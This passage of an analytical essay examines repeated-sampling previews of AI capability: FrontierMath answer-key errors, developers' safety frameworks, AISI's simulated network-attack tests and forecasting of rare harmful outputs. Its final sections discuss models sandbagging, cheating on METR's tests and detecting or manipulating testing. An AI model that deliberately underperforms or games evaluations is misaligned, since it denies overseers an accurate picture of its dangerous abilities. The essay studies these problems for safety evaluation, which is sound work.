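pass@k = (1 − e)·S(k),

unless a model happens to make the same mistake as the key. However large k becomes, pass@k can't exceed 1 − e. The table applies this formula to the October results. Its last row assumes that all 128 faulty problems of the 300 in Tiers 1–3 rejected right answers.

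| Share of keys that reject right answers | GPT-5 on the other problems, 1 run | GPT-5 on the other problems, 32 runs | Pool on the other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| 10% (Burnham's allowance) | 33% | 51% | 63% |
| 33% (share flagged in May) | 44% | 69% | 85% |
| 43% (all faulty problems) | 51% | 81% | 99% |

The last row is probably too extreme, since some faults may have left the accepted answer unchanged and models may have matched a few wrong keys. Still, it changes what GPT-5's flattening curve means. If the answer keys were correct, gains that nearly stop at 46 percent would mean that GPT-5 could hardly ever solve the remaining problems. But if a third or more of the keys are wrong, GPT-5 had already solved at least two thirds of the problems it could get credit for, and its gains would shrink because few of those were left.

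The errors also weaken Burnham's check on ten unsolved problems. Suppose a third of the keys in Tiers 1–3 were wrong and no model ever matched one. About 97 of the 125 unsolved problems would then have had wrong keys. In a random ten, about eight would have had wrong keys, so GPT-5 could have succeeded on only about two, even with 100 extra attempts at each. Burnham's conclusion that 20 percent of the benchmark was out of reach also no longer holds, because a limit of 70 percent and a third for faulty problems add up to more than 100 percent.

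A forecaster who sees only the scores can't tell whether a problem is unsolved because its answer key is wrong or because it is too hard. Looking at the answers helps a little, because a model that keeps giving the same rejected answer may be right, but it may also be repeating the same mistake. The person who wrote one unsolved Tier 4 problem told Epoch AI that he thought models got it wrong because they relied on a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. Agreement among attempts can therefore help identify which problems to review, but someone still has to check the mathematics.

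Wrong answer keys matter much less for ranking models, because they lower every model's score. Epoch AI found that all models scored higher on the corrected version and their order stayed similar.

The errors don't explain why the preview failed on Tier 4. A problem counted as newly solved only if GPT-5.4 Pro's answer matched the answer key, so earlier models had failed on it unless the problem or its grading changed in between. Epoch AI made such changes to two Tier 4 problems in January. GPT-5 Pro turned out to have solved one of them, which might raise the October pool from 9 problems to 10. Epoch AI gave the corrected version of the other to every model that had scored above 10 percent, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Even with a pool of 10, at least 8 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 solutions would fall outside it.

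### Scores after the correction

When the corrected version came out, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. The projection of 70 percent in the first half of 2026 had therefore been met and exceeded by 17 points, but on a version of the test in which models could get credit for many more problems. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI also calculated new scores for some older models. The fairest test of the October preview would grade both the old and new runs with the corrected answer keys. The old models would also have to retry any problem whose wording Epoch AI changed.

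On Tier 4, the published figures show that models learned to solve problems outside the earlier pool. Claude Fable 5's score corresponds to 36 of the 41 private problems that remained. Even if those 36 included all 12 corrected problems and all 20 that models had solved by March, the other 4 were problems that Epoch AI had not changed and no model had solved by March. The same calculation is inconclusive for Tiers 1–3, where Claude Fable 5 solved about 248 problems, fewer than the 288 obtained by adding the 123 corrected problems to the October pool of 165.

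In September, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 97.6 percent on the corrected Tier 4, solving 40 of the 41 problems. The same table gives 83.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 73.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ran the tests of its own models and reported the best score at any reasoning setting. It gave no score for Tiers 1–3, where the highest score Epoch AI reported when the corrected version was released was Claude Fable 5's 87 percent. Astra left only one Tier 4 problem unsolved, so Tier 4 offers almost no room to test a prediction about its successor.

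Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, present a replacement that doesn't need an answer key. A model must prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Astra solved two, or 3 percent, with a budget of $300 per problem. By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17 between them, or a quarter, according to Epoch AI (2026).

Those 17 problems could serve for a while as a new pool for predicting later models' results. All the published training cutoffs for models Epoch AI had tested by then were in June 2026 or earlier, before any of the solutions existed. Later models may have been trained on the solutions, in which case their success on those problems would be little evidence of whether earlier successes predict later ones.

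## What previews are worth in safety evaluations

A preview that usually overestimates the next model's score can be a useful warning even if it is a poor forecast. A forecaster treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, but for people who test models for dangerous abilities, underestimates are worse. An overestimate leads the developer to build safeguards earlier than necessary, while an underestimate means the next model arrives before its safeguards are ready.

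Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1 of 100 attempts. Evaluators can study that attempt, find which steps usually fail, and check whether the success was a fluke. The developer can then prepare monitoring and access limits, and warn the people who would defend against misuse, before a successor completes the task routinely. Anthropic had this kind of warning when Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally succeeded at one security task, before Claude Mythos Preview succeeded far more often.

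A 1 percent success rate can also be dangerous in itself. Attackers who can make 100 attempts and tell which one worked don't need a better model. Someone breaking into a computer usually knows at once whether an attempt worked, but someone trying to make a biological weapon might need a laboratory to find out.

### Setting up the test

Evaluators first choose a task, which should be as close as possible to the harm itself. Testing the task's component skills separately is a poor substitute, as Qu's string experiments showed.

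Evaluators also need a checker to identify which attempts succeed. When successes are rare, an expert can examine every attempt that passes the checker. Attempts it wrongly rejects are harder to catch, because few people will read 99 failures as carefully. Evaluators should also decide beforehand how to count cheating, a choice that greatly changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The number of attempts depends on the margin, meaning how much improvement the developer wants to allow for. Suppose the developer wants a warning before any successor succeeds half the time, and assumes that the successor's odds of success will be at most w times the current model's. The current model's success rate should then trigger action once it reaches

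p = 1 / (1 + w).

The table shows how many attempts it takes to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success at that rate, and how many tokens those attempts use in total if each uses 100 million.

| Assumed improvement in odds (w) | Success rate that triggers action | Attempts needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9% | 32 | 3 billion |
| 100 times | 1% | about 300 | 30 billion |
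| 1,000 times | 0.1% | about 3,000 | 300 billion |

The weak point is w, which a developer can estimate from the improvements between earlier pairs of models on similar tasks. The developer should use one of the largest improvements, because an average would give too little warning about half the time. Even the largest past improvement may be too small if the successor has new pretraining.

Finally, the evaluators decide what result will trigger action. One success in 300 attempts is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the rate is 1 percent. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent would succeed at least once in 300 attempts 26 percent of the time. A sensible rule might require more attempts and an expert review after the first success, and new safeguards if they confirm the result. Setting the rule beforehand makes it harder for a developer to explain away an inconvenient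 result.

### What developers have promised

Developers' published policies cover parts of this procedure. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says it tests models at their strongest settings, with the best available supporting software and in versions that almost never refuse. It regards any one test result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. In describing this approach, OpenAI doesn't mention how many attempts the model gets.

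OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can either decide whether the model has reached a capability level or ask for deeper tests, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a system "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", without waiting for a formal decision. A rare success could be grounds for starting that work.

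OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) repeats the lower-bound rule and says the company will include "appropriate safety margins", but gives no figure for them. It also says OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This policy partly makes up for small samples, because a lack of successes does not by itself clear a model.

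According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the original policy required a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to determine how large the buffer should be.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the rules that replaced it. Evaluators had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from a model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve, through further training and better methods, before the next full round of tests. That round was due after a performance gain equivalent to quadrupling the training compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning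 and other methods. If a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 requires a Risk Report every three to six months, with evidence about the models' abilities and an argument about the remaining risk. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Leaving the tests unspecified lets evaluators adopt better ones as they appear, but makes it harder for outsiders to say that a particular result should have led to action.

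OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, show how quickly a reassuring result can become outdated. In April 2025, OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below High in all three categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treated the new models as High in two of the three. In August, OpenAI said its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that it had concluded after more tests that the model was Critical. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, 17 months after o3. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

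### Less effort than later users will make

One criticism of tests before release is that evaluators make far fewer attempts than users will. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models answer billions a day. If a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million, a test with 1,000 queries has a 0.1 percent chance of finding one, while a billion queries would produce about 1,000 harmful answers.

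Evaluators may also give each attempt too little compute. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains that the institute limits its standard hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it did so on the sixth as well. AISI notes that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety.

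Users also keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Anthropic's 2025 rules allowed for this by including some safety margin in case someone fine-tuned or stole the model in the months after testing, though Anthropic said the size of the effect was very difficult to estimate.

OpenAI and Anthropic both remove or reduce a model's refusals before testing its abilities, whereas ordinary users have to get past the released model's safeguards. Tests before release can therefore overestimate what most users will get from a model, though they can still underestimate what a persistent, well-funded group could get.

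### The 32-step network attack

Tests on AISI's simulated company network show how much warning one model's results gave about the next. McFadyen and colleagues explain that the task's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, which lets evaluators measure partial progress.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports ten attempts by each of two Anthropic models, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10.

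Opus 4.6's pass@10 was zero, so an evaluator who counted only complete attacks would have had no warning of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6's partial progress was more informative. If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, its average of 16 steps would imply a 95 percent success rate per step and a 22 percent chance of finishing. A model with that chance would fail ten times in a row about 9 percent of the time. An evaluator who made this calculation would have expected complete attacks soon, or might have suspected that the later steps were harder. Real attempts include retries, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

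Ten attempts leave very little margin for improvement in the next model. Ten failures can't rule out a success rate of 26 percent, and if that were the true rate, a successor with three times the odds would succeed more than half the time. To allow for a hundredfold improvement in odds, an evaluator would need about 300 attempts.

Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts in April were direct evidence that a later version might finish more often. Taken at face value, the newer checkpoint's single-attempt rate of 60 percent equals what the April version would achieve in two or three attempts. The April version's pass@10 of 97 percent was far too high as a forecast, but it was right as a warning that complete attacks could soon become common. The samples are too small to show how much the model improved. If both versions had the same success rate, results at least as far apart as 3 and 6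 in 10 would occur by chance about 37 percent of the time.

The second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment, gave less warning. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it. AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts. An early obstacle in a long task can hide how well a model would do on the rest, and evaluators could check for this by starting some attempts beyond the obstacle.

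There was also little time to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months after Opus 4.6 came out, and AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview the following month. An evaluator who tested only every six months could have missed both changes. AISI points out that large improvements don't always come with a new release, so safety evaluators should treat a new checkpoint as a successor. The next model to reach a given level may also come from another company. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the April version of Mythos Preview.

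These figures don't measure how often the models would succeed against a well-defended company, because AISI gave the models access to the network, the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences. Real defenders might notice the first failed attempt and prevent the next nine.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The network attack tests an ability, or what a model can do when told to. Evaluators also want to know a model's dispositions, or what it tends to do, such as whether it agrees to harmful requests or tries to gain power nobody gave it. Repeated sampling can measure either, but a rare success and a rare lapse support different predictions about the next model.

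Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast rare unwanted outputs when the same model answers many more queries. For each query, they measure the probability that the model gives the unwanted output. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest ones. The problem is similar to estimating the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Statisticians use extreme-value theory for such problems because it describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample does.

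In this case, the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in 10^8, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10^6. The negative logarithm has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the pattern continues, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 3.4 for 100,000, which is a probability of about 1 in 2,400. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

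The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 72 percent across all the test sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk in about a third of cases, compared with nearly three quarters for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The first method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though such answers may not reflect what a model would do in practice.

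Even if no single query is very risky, the risks can add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

The forecasts assume that later queries are of the same kind as those in the test. Attackers who change their requests after each refusal would break that assumption. The forecasts also covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, far fewer than the billions a popular model receives.

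More importantly, these forecasts are about one fixed model. Developers want a successor to be better at programming and science, so there is some reason to expect the current model's rare successes on such tasks to become common. But developers usually train against harmful dispositions, so a lapse that occurs once in 1,000 queries may disappear in the next model, or become more common if the training accidentally rewards it. Evaluators can't tell which will happen from the old model's rate alone. GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating in METR's tests shows that a newer model doesn't always behave better.

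To give a harmful answer, a model usually has to agree to help and then give help that works. Suppose an old model agrees to 1 percent of harmful requests and gives a working answer in 1 percent of those cases, so 1 request in 10,000 leads to real help. If its successor agrees to only 0.1 percent but gives a working answer 80 percent of the time, the figure rises to 8 in 10,000. By this measure, the successor is eight times as dangerous even though it refuses more often. An evaluator who looked only at the old model's overall rate of 1 in 10,000 could not have predicted this.

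Evaluators should measure a model's abilities and dispositions separately. They can use a version of the current model that doesn't refuse to preview the successor's abilities, then measure the successor's dispositions once it exists. The second step can take fairly little compute, because someone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate the chance of a specific answer without sampling the model thousands of times.

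### When a clean result is misleading

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to succeed, too rarely for the sample to detect but often enough for training to make success common. The problem is worst for long tasks because evaluators can run few attempts. If each attempt uses 100 million tokens, an evaluator might manage ten but not 3,000. Milestones help because they can show progress without a complete success. Anthropic's 2025 policy also used easier tasks as an early warning. Anthropic expected a model to handle a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours before it could automate AI research, and planned to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model could handle those tasks.

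Repeated sampling fails more completely when a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. The calculations above assume that the model tries to succeed on every attempt. A model that could always complete a task but deliberately failed 99 percent of the time would look just like one with a 1 percent success rate. If it deliberately failed every time, 3,000 attempts would reveal no more than a single attempt would. In Version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

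In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says that if a model can and does sandbag, it will find a way of testing that overcomes this or use "a conservative upper bound" on the model's true performance, but it doesn't explain how to calculate that bound. A sudden drop from an earlier checkpoint's score on the same task would be suspicious, but a careful sandbagger could avoid this by matching the old score. A verified success still proves that a model has an ability, however rarely it shows it, but a lack of successes is evidence that the model lacks the ability only if the evaluators have good reason to believe it was trying.
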